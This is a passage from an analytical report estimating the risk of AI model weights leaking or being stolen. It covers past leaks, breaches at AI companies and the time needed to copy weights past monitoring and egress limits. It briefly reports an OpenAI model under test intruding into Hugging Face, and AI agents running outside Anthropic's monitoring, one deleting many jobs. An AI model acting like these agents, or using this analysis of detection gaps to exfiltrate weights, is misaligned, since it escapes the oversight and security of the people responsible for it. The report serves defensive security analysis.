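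Mensch said that the main stage of training finished on the day Mistral released another model, Mistral 7B (27 September 2023). He did not say when the customer received the leaked model, but the customer can't have had the finished version before that date, so it leaked at most four months after Mistral shared it.

Mistral made no visible attempt to get the files removed. Mensch commented on the Hugging Face page, suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution". He described the model as old and said that Mistral had made good progress since. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that the leaked model matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open model, in most early tests, and that only GPT-4 did better on one benchmark.

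### Why LLaMA was likely to leak

| | NovelAI | LLaMA | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had lawful access | The company's staff | Approved researchers, number unknown | Staff of a few early customers |
| Route | Intrusion | Recipient | Recipient's employee |
| Approximate size | 2 to 4 GB per image checkpoint | 236 GB for four models | 35 to 44 GB |
| Time from sharing to leak | Not shared | About a week | Four months at most |
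| Owner's response | Takedown notices | Closed the link, takedown notices | Asked for credit |

The sizes are calculated from parameter counts. NovelAI built its image model on Stable Diffusion, an open model with about a billion parameters at 2 or 4 bytes each. The four LLaMA models have 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters, or 118 billion in all, at 2 bytes each. The figure for Mistral assumes 70 billion parameters at 4 or 5 bits each.

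Better defences against hackers would not have prevented the LLaMA and Mistral leaks, because Meta and Mistral had voluntarily given the weights to outside recipients. But three cases are too few to show that recipients cause most leaks. If recipients caused half of all leaks, a sample of three would still include at least two such leaks half the time. Recipients' public postings are also easier to notice than quiet thefts.

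The chance of a leak depends heavily on the number of recipients. The formula for employees with access also applies here, with q now the chance that a given recipient leaks the model while it is still restricted. Assuming q is 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one leak is 1% with 10 recipients, about 10% with 100 and 63% with 1,000. Meta would have had 1,000 recipients if it had approved just 1% of the 100,000 requests.

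The risk of a leak depends on how many people can open the weights file rather than how many organisations hold it. Mistral dealt with only a few customers, but an employee of one of them leaked the model, and anyone else there with access to the file could have done the same. Mistral may not have known how many such people there were.

LLaMA's recipients also had less reason than most employees to keep the file private, because they were outsiders who had filled in a form and had no job at Meta to lose. Meta is not publicly known to have sued the leaker, although it could probably have traced the link. Stella Biderman, who runs the non-profit research lab EleutherAI, told The Verge that ignoring the terms of such releases would damage trust and make people less willing to share models. That harm falls on researchers in general, so it does little to deter any one person.

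So many people wanted a copy of LLaMA that the leaker could also expect a large and grateful audience. For these reasons a leak was likely, though it would have been hard to predict that it would take only a week.

### Which other checkpoints have recipients

A developer that gives its weights to no one avoids leaks by recipients, but intruders, insiders or its own mistakes could still expose them. Blumenthal and Hawley asked Meta whether it had considered letting researchers test a model without receiving its weights, either by querying it through an online interface or by running it in a restricted environment that Meta controlled. Neither method suits every study, because some researchers need the weights themselves.

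If a university group trains a misaligned research model, decides not to publish it, and sends it to colleagues at two other institutions, each colleague may put it on a shared drive that students and visitors can open. If 20 people have access, and q is again assumed to be 1 in 1,000 per person, the chance of a leak is about 2%. If the copies spread to 200 people because nobody keeps a list, the chance is about 18%.

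The true q for such a group could be well below LLaMA's, because colleagues who expect to write papers together have reputations to protect, and far fewer strangers want a model that someone has deliberately made worse. But collaborators may have no written agreement about the file, and may not realise that the makers object to publishing it. Academics who routinely release their own models could easily pass it on in good faith.

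Universities may not have anyone whose job is to prevent model leaks. At a Senate hearing in July 2023, published as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said that universities needed ethics review boards for AI like those for biology and medicine. He thought existing boards lacked the expertise and procedures to review AI research. He was worried about openly published code that a rich bad actor could turn into something dangerous, but an AI review board could also ask who will receive a withheld model and what they have agreed to do with it.

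### The restricted releases that held

A restricted release is one in which the owner gives the weights to selected outsiders and asks them not to pass them on. Two such releases, LLaMA and Mistral, are known to have leaked in 2023 and early 2024. If owners made 20 restricted releases in that time, the leak rate was 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 32%. If they made 1,000, the rate was 0.2%, with an interval of about 0.02% to 0.7%. These intervals don't overlap, so we would learn more by counting the releases that didn't leak than by finding one or two more leaks.

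This calculation should exclude NovelAI because the company did not share its model with anyone. Its leak should count toward a rate per firm-year among companies that kept their models private, as in the count of source-code thefts.

Some restricted releases seem not to have leaked. OpenAI shared the full version of GPT-2 with a few research groups for several months in 2019 before publishing it, and no leak from them is known. Meta told Vice that it had shared LLaMA in the same way as its earlier large language models. Any of those earlier models that did not leak belong in the denominator of the leak rate. They also bear on the senators' complaint that Meta should have expected a leak. If several had not leaked, Meta had some grounds for thinking LLaMA would not either.

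Hugging Face would be a good place to start a proper count because it lets owners "gate" a model, so that people must request access before downloading it. Some owners approve every request automatically, which hardly restricts the model. A researcher could list all the models that required manual approval on a given date, without checking whether they had leaked, and follow each one until it leaked or its owner published or withdrew it. A model that stayed restricted for three months would count as a quarter of a release-year.

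The researcher would next search model-sharing sites and torrents for copies. Comparing content hashes would catch exact copies but miss altered ones. After Mistral's customer leaked a quantised file, for example, another user soon posted an expanded version of it, so the researcher would also need to compare the weights themselves or the models' answers. The researcher would then have to read the licences, because some allow approved users to share the model further, and a copy posted under such a licence isn't a leak.

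Early-access programmes would be harder to count because companies rarely announce who has received a model. Mistral's became widely known only because the model leaked, so a list compiled from news reports would make such programmes look far riskier than they are. A trusted third party could instead ask developers, in confidence, how many outside organisations had received weights, how many people there could open the files, how long the restriction lasted and whether any copy leaked. For academic models, a researcher could randomly sample papers that offer weights on request and ask their authors the same questions.

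For each release, the count should record the number of recipients and some measure of demand, such as the number of access requests. Otherwise hundreds of obscure gated models could produce a low average leak rate that would be no guide to the risk for a model as sought-after as LLaMA. Even a careful search would miss copies that recipients shared privately, so the measured rate of public leaks would be a lower bound on the rate of all leaks.

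## Breaches at AI companies from 2023 to 2026, and whether they reached the weights

A developer that shares its weights with nobody can still lose them to an intruder, as NovelAI did in 2022. Estimating that risk requires knowing how often someone who breaks into an AI company reaches the weights. General breach records can't be used for this because they don't include whether the victim had model weights. The publicly known breaches at AI companies since 2023 allow a first, very rough estimate. Companies have confirmed that an intruder reached private weights in only one of these breaches.

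### Two intrusions at Fireworks AI

That company is Fireworks AI, a Californian firm that runs and trains models for more than 10,000 business customers. It deals mainly in open models, whose weights are public, but customers also use it to train private versions of their own.

On 6 October 2026, Fireworks found that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that the intruder reached settings for evaluation jobs in a limited number of customer accounts. The settings included keys and tokens that customers had stored as secrets. In its first notice, which *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) dates to 9 October, Fireworks said there was no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets, training data or traffic.

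The second intrusion came through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. The provider had a security incident on 23 October, and the next day an intruder went through the provider to reach those machines and run an unauthorised program on them. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said this breach involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data.

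Fireworks published a much longer list of losses on 9 November, after bringing in investigators from the security company Palo Alto Networks. The investigators had found that the first intrusion also affected customers' account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", as quoted by Claims Journal. The public learned that models were involved 34 days after the intrusion was discovered.

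*AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that investigators blamed a well-known criminal group that was after money. The group apparently wanted to resell access to models, so it may have come across the weights while looking for credentials. Fireworks has linked this group to the first intrusion, but Claims Journal notes that the company did not say who was responsible for the second. Someone counting breaches could reasonably record one or two.

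### What "incomplete models" could mean

Fireworks confirmed that an intruder reached some customers' private weights, but not that the intruder copied them. Press accounts are inconsistent on this point. 杨, for example, says in a heading that weights leaked out, but in the text below lists them among the data that the intruder accessed.

The word "incomplete" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the checkpoint was saved before training finished, which is how 杨 translates it. It could equally mean that the intruder reached only some of a finished model's files, since large models are usually split across several. Fireworks might even have meant adapters, which don't work without a base model.

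A thief would gain much more from some of these possibilities than from others. Someone with only some of a large model's files can't run the original model. A partly trained checkpoint will run, and it may be nearly as good as the finished version if the customer started from an open model that already worked well. An adapter for an open model would give the thief the complete fine-tuned model, because anyone can download the base model.

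杨 reports that after the breach, Fireworks moved some training jobs to an isolated environment with extra protection for storage. This slightly favours the partly trained reading, but Fireworks would probably have done the same to protect customers' datasets even if no checkpoints had been involved.

Fireworks has not said which customers' models the intruder reached or how many, and a rate per checkpoint depends on that number. A customer's risk is the host's breach rate multiplied by the share of models that a typical breach exposes. If a host stores one private model for each of 10,000 customers and an intruder copies 20 of them, each customer has a 0.2% chance of losing its model in that breach. If a single credential opens every customer's storage, the chance is close to 100%.

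A host can protect some kinds of data by not storing them. Several of Fireworks' services store no prompts or answers by default, and the company found no evidence that any had leaked. This approach doesn't work for a customer's model, because the host needs the weights to answer requests.

### Effects on Notion, Cursor and Uber

Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, used Fireworks to run open models and to classify customers' chats with its AI assistant. According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), Fireworks told Notion on 2 November that intruders had accessed a small set of data, which turned out to be artificial test data. Notion cut its connection to Fireworks by the next morning and deleted its data there on 4 November. On 6 November, Fireworks said that customer data might also be involved, and on 8 November it confirmed that this included a dataset with chat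 transcripts. The incident affected fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces.

Notion, like the public, therefore received a reassuring first report and then a worse one. Investigators often need weeks to work out what an intruder accessed, so a statement in the first few days that no weights were involved is weak evidence. The deletion on 4 November could limit further losses but not remove any copy already made.

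Cursor, which makes AI tools for programmers, says in *An update on our recent security incident* that an attacker obtained a key Cursor had issued to Fireworks and used it to copy records of coding sessions. A small number of the records contained other credentials, which the attacker used to reach some of Cursor's business software and, from there, archived source code. On 29 October the attacker also planted a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace, where it stayed for about 11 hours. Up to 5,000 users may have received it.

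Cursor does not mention weights among the losses. It keeps the code for its current products in a separate system, which the attacker never accessed. This is some evidence that separation works, since the attacker had moved through several of Cursor's other systems.

Uber lost drivers' licence data from a cloud environment it had built for Fireworks. David reports that the intruder logged in with Fireworks' valid credentials and that Uber's alerts never fired. He adds that the companies' public statements don't confirm that a single intrusion caused all three customers' losses. Treating the losses as independent breaches would still be a mistake, since all three companies trace them to Fireworks.

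### Breaches where weights are not known to have left

In early 2023, an intruder got into an internal forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work, and took details about the design of the company's technology. The New York Times, which revealed the breach in July 2024, reported that the intruder did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. OpenAI's executives told employees about the breach in April 2023 but decided not to tell the public because the intruder had taken no information about customers or partners.

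OpenAI's silence shows how breach reporting can miss losses of company secrets. If an intruder had stolen weights but no customer data from another developer, that developer could have kept the theft private for the same reason.

In July 2026, the model-sharing site Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion by an OpenAI model that was being tested. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models, but that doesn't establish whether anyone copied private ones. Hugging Face stores many private models, including the roughly 1,000 that were accessible with a single exposed token in the case Wiz found. When the company published the notice, it was still investigating whether the intrusion had affected customers' data.

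In April 2026, a small group of people used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview without permission. Anthropic had restricted the model to selected organisations because of its skill at hacking, and Bloomberg reported that the group had reached it through an outside vendor's systems. The group could put questions to the model and read its answers, but this did not give them its weights. A count of checkpoint leaks should therefore exclude the incident, which was a failure to control who used the model.

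In October, researchers at the security start-up Cathedral said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours, reaching salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion, according to eSecurity Planet. The company said the intrusion exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations. Anthropic and Cathedral disagree about how serious the intrusion was and whether Cathedral followed the rules for such research.

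The Cathedral case is weaker evidence about weights than a criminal break-in would be, because researchers demonstrating a weakness can stop once they have proof, while a thief who wanted a model would have reason to keep going. The outcome therefore doesn't show how hard it would have been to get from Anthropic's business systems to its checkpoints.

Companies that supply AI developers and their customers have also been breached. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) describes a breach at the vendor Mixpanel that affected information about some of OpenAI's users. In May 2026 hackers got into a cloud account belonging to Braintrust, which helps companies evaluate their AI systems. SecurityWeek reports that the hackers probably obtained the keys that Braintrust's customers use to access AI models. A thief can use such a key to run up a customer's bill, but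 it normally gives access to a model's answers and not to its weights.

| Date | Company | Way in | What the intruder reached | Did weights leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | OpenAI | Not disclosed | Staff discussions of its technology | Not according to press reports |
| November 2025 | OpenAI | Vendor | Information about some users | None reported |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Vendor | Use of a restricted model | None reported |
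| May 2026 | Braintrust | Cloud account | Customers' keys to AI models | None reported |
| July 2026 | Hugging Face | AI model under test | Internal datasets and credentials | None reported |
| October 2026 | Fireworks AI | Internal credentials; cloud provider | Secrets, datasets, incomplete models | Intruder reached some; copying unconfirmed |
| October 2026 | Cursor | Key held by a vendor | Coding records, archived source code | None reported |
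| October 2026 | Anthropic | Third-party software | Salary records, internal messages | No, according to Anthropic |

At least five of the eight rows involve outside companies. Vendors need some access to do their work, and a developer can't directly control how well they protect it. But a vendor that handles user statistics or staff messages doesn't need the weights, so a breach there should rarely expose them. Fireworks is different because its business is running and training customers' models, so an intruder there starts much closer to the weights than one who gets into a developer's payroll software.

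### The safety report's statement

Bengio and colleagues state that no theft of model weights had been confirmed and publicly documented as of December 2025. This seems to conflict with the leaks at NovelAI, Meta and Mistral, which were all public by early 2024.

The leaks at Meta and Mistral are consistent with the statement, because it is about thefts and they were unauthorised releases by recipients.

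NovelAI's loss is harder to reconcile with the safety report's statement, because it was a theft in the ordinary sense and the company publicly confirmed it in a takedown notice. The most likely explanation is that the report is about general-purpose AI, while NovelAI had adapted an open image generator for one kind of picture. The statement holds for leading developers' general-purpose models, but if it is meant to cover all AI models, it overlooks at least one case.

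The Fireworks breach can't make a statement about 2025 false, but it affects whether the same statement would be true a year later. Fireworks has publicly confirmed that an intruder reached private weights. It has not confirmed that the intruder took them, and nothing suggests that they belonged to a leading developer's flagship model. An updated statement could still say that there is no confirmed theft of a complete general-purpose model, but it should mention that an intruder has reached customers' weights at a hosting company. No AI company is publicly known to have confirmed a theft of its weights between December 2025 and early December 2026.

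The absence of confirmed thefts is limited evidence that none occurred, because owners may miss a theft or keep quiet about it. If three thefts had taken place and each had a one-in-five chance of becoming public, the chance that none became public would be 0.8^3, or about 51%. The record therefore makes a large number of thefts unlikely but is compatible with a few.

### What share of breaches reached weights?

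One of the eight breaches in the table (13%) is confirmed to have reached private weights. The 95% confidence interval is 0.3% to 53%, so the data are consistent with breaches exposing weights very rarely or about half the time.

Other reasonable ways of counting give different shares. If only confirmed copying counts, the share is zero. It rises from one in eight to one in five if we leave out the three cases that had little chance of exposing weights: the Mixpanel breach, the unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview, and the breach at Braintrust, which is not known to hold any. Starting the count in October 2022 would add NovelAI, where the intruder certainly got the model.

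| What is counted | Cases | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight breaches, if reaching weights is enough | 1 of 8 | 13% | 0.3% to 53% |
| All eight breaches, if only confirmed copying counts | 0 of 8 | 0% | 0% to 37% |
| Without the three least relevant cases | 1 of 5 | 20% | 0.5% to 72% |
| All eight breaches plus NovelAI | 2 of 9 | 22% | 3% to 60% |

These intervals account only for chance. They are calculated as if each breach were an independent draw from the same pool, which is plainly untrue of Fireworks and Cursor, and as if every "none reported" meant no. Anyone relying on Fireworks' first notice in mid-October 2026 would have recorded a no for that company too.

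The bigger problem is that the list includes only breaches that made the news. Most break-ins at small AI companies probably never do, and few of those can have reached weights without somebody noticing the model in circulation. Suppose 300 companies have private models (an invented figure), and each has the 8.4% yearly chance of an incident that Cyentia estimates for the information sector. About 100 company-years between 2023 and 2026 would then include an incident. If an intruder reached weights only at Fireworks, the share would be about 1% instead of 13%. Cyentia's events include website outages and other incidents in which nobody broke in, so 1% is probably too low for actual intrusions.

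Secrecy biases the estimate in the other direction, because unreported breaches could include some of the most relevant cases. These biases are too poorly measured to offset against each other, so any further calculation would have to use a range from about 1% to perhaps 20%.

That range still combines kinds of companies that should be considered separately. In the four cases involving OpenAI and Anthropic, the only frontier developers in the table, no weights are known to have left, but with so few cases the 95% interval still extends to 60%. Among companies that store or run large numbers of models for others, one of two breaches reached weights, which is almost no basis for predicting the outcome of the next one. There are no known breaches at university groups that hold a misaligned research model, either because none has happened or because none was reported.

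Waiting for more breaches would improve the estimate slowly. If the true share of breaches that reach the weights were about one in eight, measuring it to within five percentage points would take roughly 170 well-investigated breaches. Developers could learn faster by hiring testers to start where real intruders have, such as from a vendor's login or a business application, and recording how often they reach the weights. If 60 such tests all failed, a share above about 5% would become implausible, at least for attackers no more skilled or persistent than the testers.

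## Whether file size makes checkpoints harder to take

An intruder who reaches a checkpoint still has to copy it out of the developer's network. A very large file takes a long time to move, which gives the developer more chances to notice the transfer and stop it. Large models have this advantage over most other secrets only if something slows the transfer and someone is watching.

### From parameters to hours

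A checkpoint's size is its number of parameters (individual weights) multiplied by the number of bytes that store each one, commonly two. At two bytes per parameter, a model with one trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes, and a model with eight billion takes up 16 GB. An adapter for a 70-billion-parameter model might have 200 million parameters and take up 0.4 GB, while the base model takes up 140 GB.

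Leading developers rarely publish parameter counts, but Anthropic referred to "multi-terabyte model weights" in a February 2026 risk report. Two terabytes is therefore a reasonable estimate of a frontier model's size, and may be low.

Transfer time is file size divided by connection speed. A byte is eight bits, so a 2-terabyte checkpoint is 16 trillion bits. Transferring it takes about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit per second, which some home connections reach, and about 19 days at 10 megabits per second.

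Suppose the developer has a chance p of noticing the transfer on any given day. If the days are independent, the chance that the transfer runs for T days and finishes unnoticed is:

(1 − p)^T

For p = 5% and T = 19, this is 0.95^19, or about 38%. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) use the same formula in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* and count a theft as failed if the defender detects it before the transfer finishes. They also found that compression can greatly shorten the transfer, so estimates based on a checkpoint's uncompressed size overstate how well it is protected.

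| Checkpoint | Size | Time at 1 gigabit per second | Time at 10 megabits per second | Chance of finishing unnoticed at the slower speed (p = 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters | 2 TB | 4.4 hours | 19 days | 38% |
| 70 billion parameters | 140 GB | 19 minutes | 31 hours | 94% |
| 8 billion parameters | 16 GB | 2 minutes | 3.6 hours | 99% |
| Adapter, 200 million parameters | 0.4 GB | 3 seconds | 5 minutes | Over 99.9% |

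At the faster speed, even the trillion-parameter model would get out unnoticed 99% of the time.

### How good is the monitoring?

The 5% daily chance of detection is an assumption, and the result for a frontier model depends heavily on it. Over 19 days, the thief has an 83% chance of finishing unnoticed if the daily chance of detection is 1%, and about a 1% chance if it is 20%.

For skilled attackers, p may be well below 5%. The SolarWinds intruders went undetected for about 14 months. If their victims had had a 5% chance of noticing them each day, the chance of them staying hidden that long would have been less than one in a billion. That operation is famous partly because it lasted so long, and sending terabytes out of a network is more conspicuous than being inside it. But if p were 0.5%, a 19-day transfer would still have a 91% chance of finishing unnoticed.

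The days are not independent either, because monitoring that misses a transfer on Monday will often miss it on Tuesday for the same reason. Suppose there is an even chance that the developer's monitoring covers the thief's route. If it does, it has a 10% chance of catching the transfer each day, and if it doesn't, it never catches the transfer. The chance of detection on the first day is still 5%, but the chance of finishing unnoticed after 19 days rises from 38% to 57%.

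Monitoring gaps do occur at frontier developers. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security researcher's summary of a later risk report, describes AI agents that ran outside Anthropic's monitoring on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic found out because one of them deleted a large number of jobs. The incident shows that a company can discover a gap through visible damage, which copying a checkpoint doesn't cause. It doesn't show that a large transfer would have gone unseen, because this monitoring covers the use of AI agents rather than network traffic.

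### The volumes in earlier cases

Several of the earlier cases involved as much data as a large checkpoint. The last column of the table shows how many parameters a model of the same size would have, at two bytes per parameter.

| Case | Volume | Equivalent model |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft code that Lapsus$ published | 37 GB | 18.5 billion parameters |
| Nvidia files that Lapsus$ published | 150 GB | 75 billion |
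| Samsung files that Lapsus$ published | 190 GB | 95 billion |
| LLaMA, all four models | 236 GB | 118 billion |
| Nvidia files that Lapsus$ claimed to have | 1 TB | 500 billion |
| Microsoft storage account, exposed by mistake | 38 TB | 19 trillion |

Neither Nvidia nor Samsung is known to have stopped Lapsus$ because of the volume of data it was taking. If Lapsus$ took a terabyte from Nvidia in about a week, it averaged only 13 megabits per second. At that speed, taking 2 terabytes would have required about two weeks.

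The LLaMA download from Meta's servers was much faster. At that speed, a 2-terabyte checkpoint would take about two and a half hours.

Nobody is known to have copied the 38 terabytes that Microsoft exposed, but their size would not have prevented it. Even at 10 megabits per second, downloading all of it would have taken just under a year, and the link worked for almost three years.

These cases show that hundreds of gigabytes can leave a large technology company, and that tens of terabytes can remain open to the public for years. They don't show that large file size never helps prevent theft. The table includes successful transfers and publicly exposed files, but if a developer noticed unusual traffic and stopped a theft on the first day, it would probably never become public. None of the cases involves a confirmed theft of a multi-terabyte checkpoint.

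Big companies already send out a great deal of data. Brown and colleagues assume that a typical user of a text-only AI service generates ten pages of text a day, or about 30 kilobytes. With 100 million such users, the service would send out 3 terabytes a day, more than a whole frontier checkpoint. An extra 2 terabytes spread over 19 days would add less than 4% to the company's total traffic.

The same 2 terabytes would stand out in a single machine's traffic. If 1,000 servers shared the traffic equally, each would send about 3 GB a day, and a checkpoint would equal nearly two years of one server's normal output. Large file size therefore helps a developer that limits and monitors outbound traffic from the systems holding the weights, at least against an intruder who controls only a few of them. A limit on the company's total traffic would have to be too high to help.

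Network limits don't prevent some kinds of leak. LLaMA's recipients already had lawful copies, and an employee who can connect a portable drive to the right machine could carry 2 terabytes out in a pocket.

### Anthropic's egress limits

Anthropic has described an attempt to use the size of model weights as a defence. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict the flow of data out of the secure environments where the weights are. Security systems can block unusual traffic that suggests someone is taking a model.

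The egress limits were among more than 100 controls that Anthropic added at the time. In a longer report on the controls, Anthropic called most of the main ones established good practice but the egress limits more experimental. To set the limits, Anthropic also had to work out how data was leaving its systems, which improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks.

Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough "over time" that even an attacker who had otherwise badly compromised its systems would find it very difficult to take the weights before being detected. The wording implies that the limits were not yet that low in May 2025.

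If p is 5%, the detection formula implies that a transfer must last ln(0.05)/ln(0.95), or about 58 days, for the chance of an unnoticed theft to fall to 5%. For a 2-terabyte checkpoint, that means a limit of about 3.2 megabits per second, which would be strict but perhaps workable for a system that only sends out text.

For smaller files, the limit would have to be impractically low. A 140 GB model would need a limit of about 0.22 megabits per second, and a 16 GB model about 25 kilobits per second, roughly half the speed of a late-1990s dial-up modem. A 0.4 GB adapter would need about 640 bits per second, or 80 characters of text per second, and researchers could hardly do any work on a system that slow.

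Later accounts contain little information about how well Anthropic's limits work. The February 2026 risk report describes them as making large thefts "more time-consuming and detectable", a weaker claim than Anthropic hoped to make eventually. The report does not give the speed limit, a detection rate or the result of any test in which someone tried to get a large file out.

The egress limits were still on Anthropic's list of ten main controls in August 2026, according to ai.rud.is. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten without saying which six, so outsiders can't tell whether the egress limits have important exceptions. Publishing such details would help a thief, but without them nobody outside the company can estimate p.

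Anthropic's February report puts two groups outside the scope of its protections: state attackers with capabilities such as new chains of software flaws, and insiders who have or can request access to systems that process the weights. Egress limits might still slow these attackers, but the same attackers are also the most likely to know what the monitoring is designed to detect.

A stricter approach is to put the weights on an air-gapped network, with no internet connection. Anthropic said in 2025 that this might eventually become necessary and that egress limits were a step towards it. Its view of how soon this could happen has changed, and in May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years (Anthropic, *Previous goals*, 2026).

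By October, Anthropic was more optimistic. Anthropic (2026) reported that it had built prototype environments, mainly to measure how much isolation would slow down its staff, and that it planned to deploy systems that run its models in isolated environments "in the near future". It had not given physical security the same attention. If isolation works, the time needed to send a checkpoint over the internet will matter much less than who has physical access to the machines.

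### How much to adjust a borrowed rate

Any adjustment for size should compare the checkpoint with the data taken in the incidents used to estimate the base rate. In the source-code thefts, outsiders took tens or hundreds of gigabytes, and the volume didn't stop them. The source-code rate therefore needs no size discount for a checkpoint in that range. A discount is justified only if the checkpoint is much larger and the developer limits and monitors outbound data transfers.

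The adjustment also applies only to theft over a network. Suppose network theft makes up half of a developer's total leak rate, and portable drives, recipients and accidental publication make up the rest. If size and egress limits stop 70% of network thefts, the total rate falls by 35%.

The multipliers below are judgments based on the arithmetic above, since no developer has published the data needed to measure them.

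| Checkpoint | Multiply the rate of network theft by |
|---|---|
| Frontier model behind strict, monitored egress limits | 0.1 to 0.6 |
| Frontier model without them | 0.9 to 1 |
| Hosted fine-tune | 0.9 to 1 |
| Misaligned research model or adapter | 1 |

For a frontier model behind egress limits, 0.3 is a sensible central value. It is a little below the 38% for a limit of 10 megabits per second and well above the 5% for a limit of about 3. The top of the range allows for gaps in monitoring and for compression. Even 0.6 may be too low for the state attackers and well-placed insiders whom Anthropic puts out of scope.

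Without such limits, a thief can probably move a frontier checkpoint in hours, and its size provides little protection beyond the chance that someone notices the traffic. A developer that has announced egress limits but not yet made them strict belongs between the first two rows.

Hosted fine-tunes are usually small enough to copy out quickly, and a host that lets customers download their own models must allow transfers of this size. Size can still limit how many models a thief takes in one breach. Copying ten thousand 16 GB models, or 160 TB, would take about 15 days at 1 gigabit per second. If the host stores the same models as 0.4 GB adapters, the total is 4 TB, and the transfer takes about nine hours.

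File size gives misaligned research models almost no protection, since many are small adapters. To catch someone copying a 0.4 GB file, a university would have to distinguish it from the datasets, recorded lectures and software that its staff and students send every day.

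## How attacker interest and access controls change the rate

The size of a checkpoint matters only once an intruder has reached it. How often that happens depends on how many people try and how well the developer stops them. If attackers make a serious attempts in a year, and each has a chance s of success, the expected number of thefts is:

r = a × s

Attackers' interest mostly determines a, and access controls mostly determine s. Nobody has measured either for checkpoints, so anyone estimating the leak rate has to start from a past rate, such as the 0.04 source-code thefts per firm-year at ten large technology companies, and consider how the checkpoint's owner differs from those companies.

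### Who would steal frontier weights?

Model weights attract thieves because stealing them avoids the cost of training. RAND cites a training cost of $78 million for GPT-4 and a reported cost of nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief can also run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring, and the developer can't switch the copy off.

Governments also have military reasons to steal models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group that stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days taking it apart. Anthropic's attribution fits public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for the hackers behind the SolarWinds operation. A group that puts this much work into drone software would presumably want a model that is good at hacking.

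A frontier checkpoint is less useful to most other thieves than its training cost suggests. Running a 2-terabyte model takes 15 AI chips with 141 GB of memory each. Renting two servers with eight such chips each would cost about $35,000 a month, assuming $3 per chip per hour. This would deter a hobbyist but not a government or a rival AI company.

Criminals have easier ways to make money than stealing model weights. Anthropic studied several intrusions by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and threatens to publish it. Once inside, such attackers typically go straight to databases of customer information. The suspected affiliates also stole keys to AI services and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The criminals who broke into Fireworks AI apparently also wanted access to models rather than their weights.

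A criminal could profit from stealing a model without running it. Lapsus$ tried to extort Nvidia by threatening to publish its files, and a gang could do the same with a checkpoint. Some thieves also want fame, and a leading AI developer would be an impressive victim.

Good open-weight models further reduce attackers' interest, because a stolen model is worth only as much as its lead over what anyone can download. That lead shrinks as open-weight models improve, so a checkpoint should attract the most interest in the months after its training. This protects a developer's old checkpoints, but the developer usually has a newer one that attackers would still want.

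### Distillation as a substitute for theft

Rival AI companies have the hardware to run a frontier model and a commercial reason to want one. But they can get much of what they want by distillation, without stealing the model.

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA, America's civilian cybersecurity agency, accused six Chinese companies of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. The companies are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies' joint advisory describes distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy and alleges that Moonshot alone distilled 18 American models.

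CyberScoop reports that, according to the agencies, China's leaders tacitly encouraged the campaigns but did not direct them. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) says the government was likely aware of them. TechRadar reports that China's embassy in Washington had denied similar accusations earlier in the year.

Anthropic's account names seven companies. It includes five of the advisory's six, leaves out StepFun and adds Xiaomi and SenseTime. Anthropic published volumes for five campaigns against its Claude models:

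| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The companies got access through networks of fraudulent accounts, often run by resellers who use false identities and stolen payment cards. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company.

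These campaigns show strong demand for American models and a willingness to break rules to copy them, which could be a reason to expect more thefts of weights. But a company already copying a model's abilities through fake accounts has less to gain from a break-in, which carries more legal risk and may fail. In its own experiments, Anthropic found that distillation could bring large improvements with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. Anthropic's earlier post *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* says distillation takes a fraction of the time and cost of developing the same abilities independently.

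Distillation can substitute for stealing weights only when a rival can query the model. Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Claude Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public. Anyone who wants a withheld model's abilities has to steal its weights or get hold of someone else's access. Distillation therefore probably lowers attackers' interest in the weights of publicly available models, but does little to lower it for models that developers consider too dangerous to sell widely.

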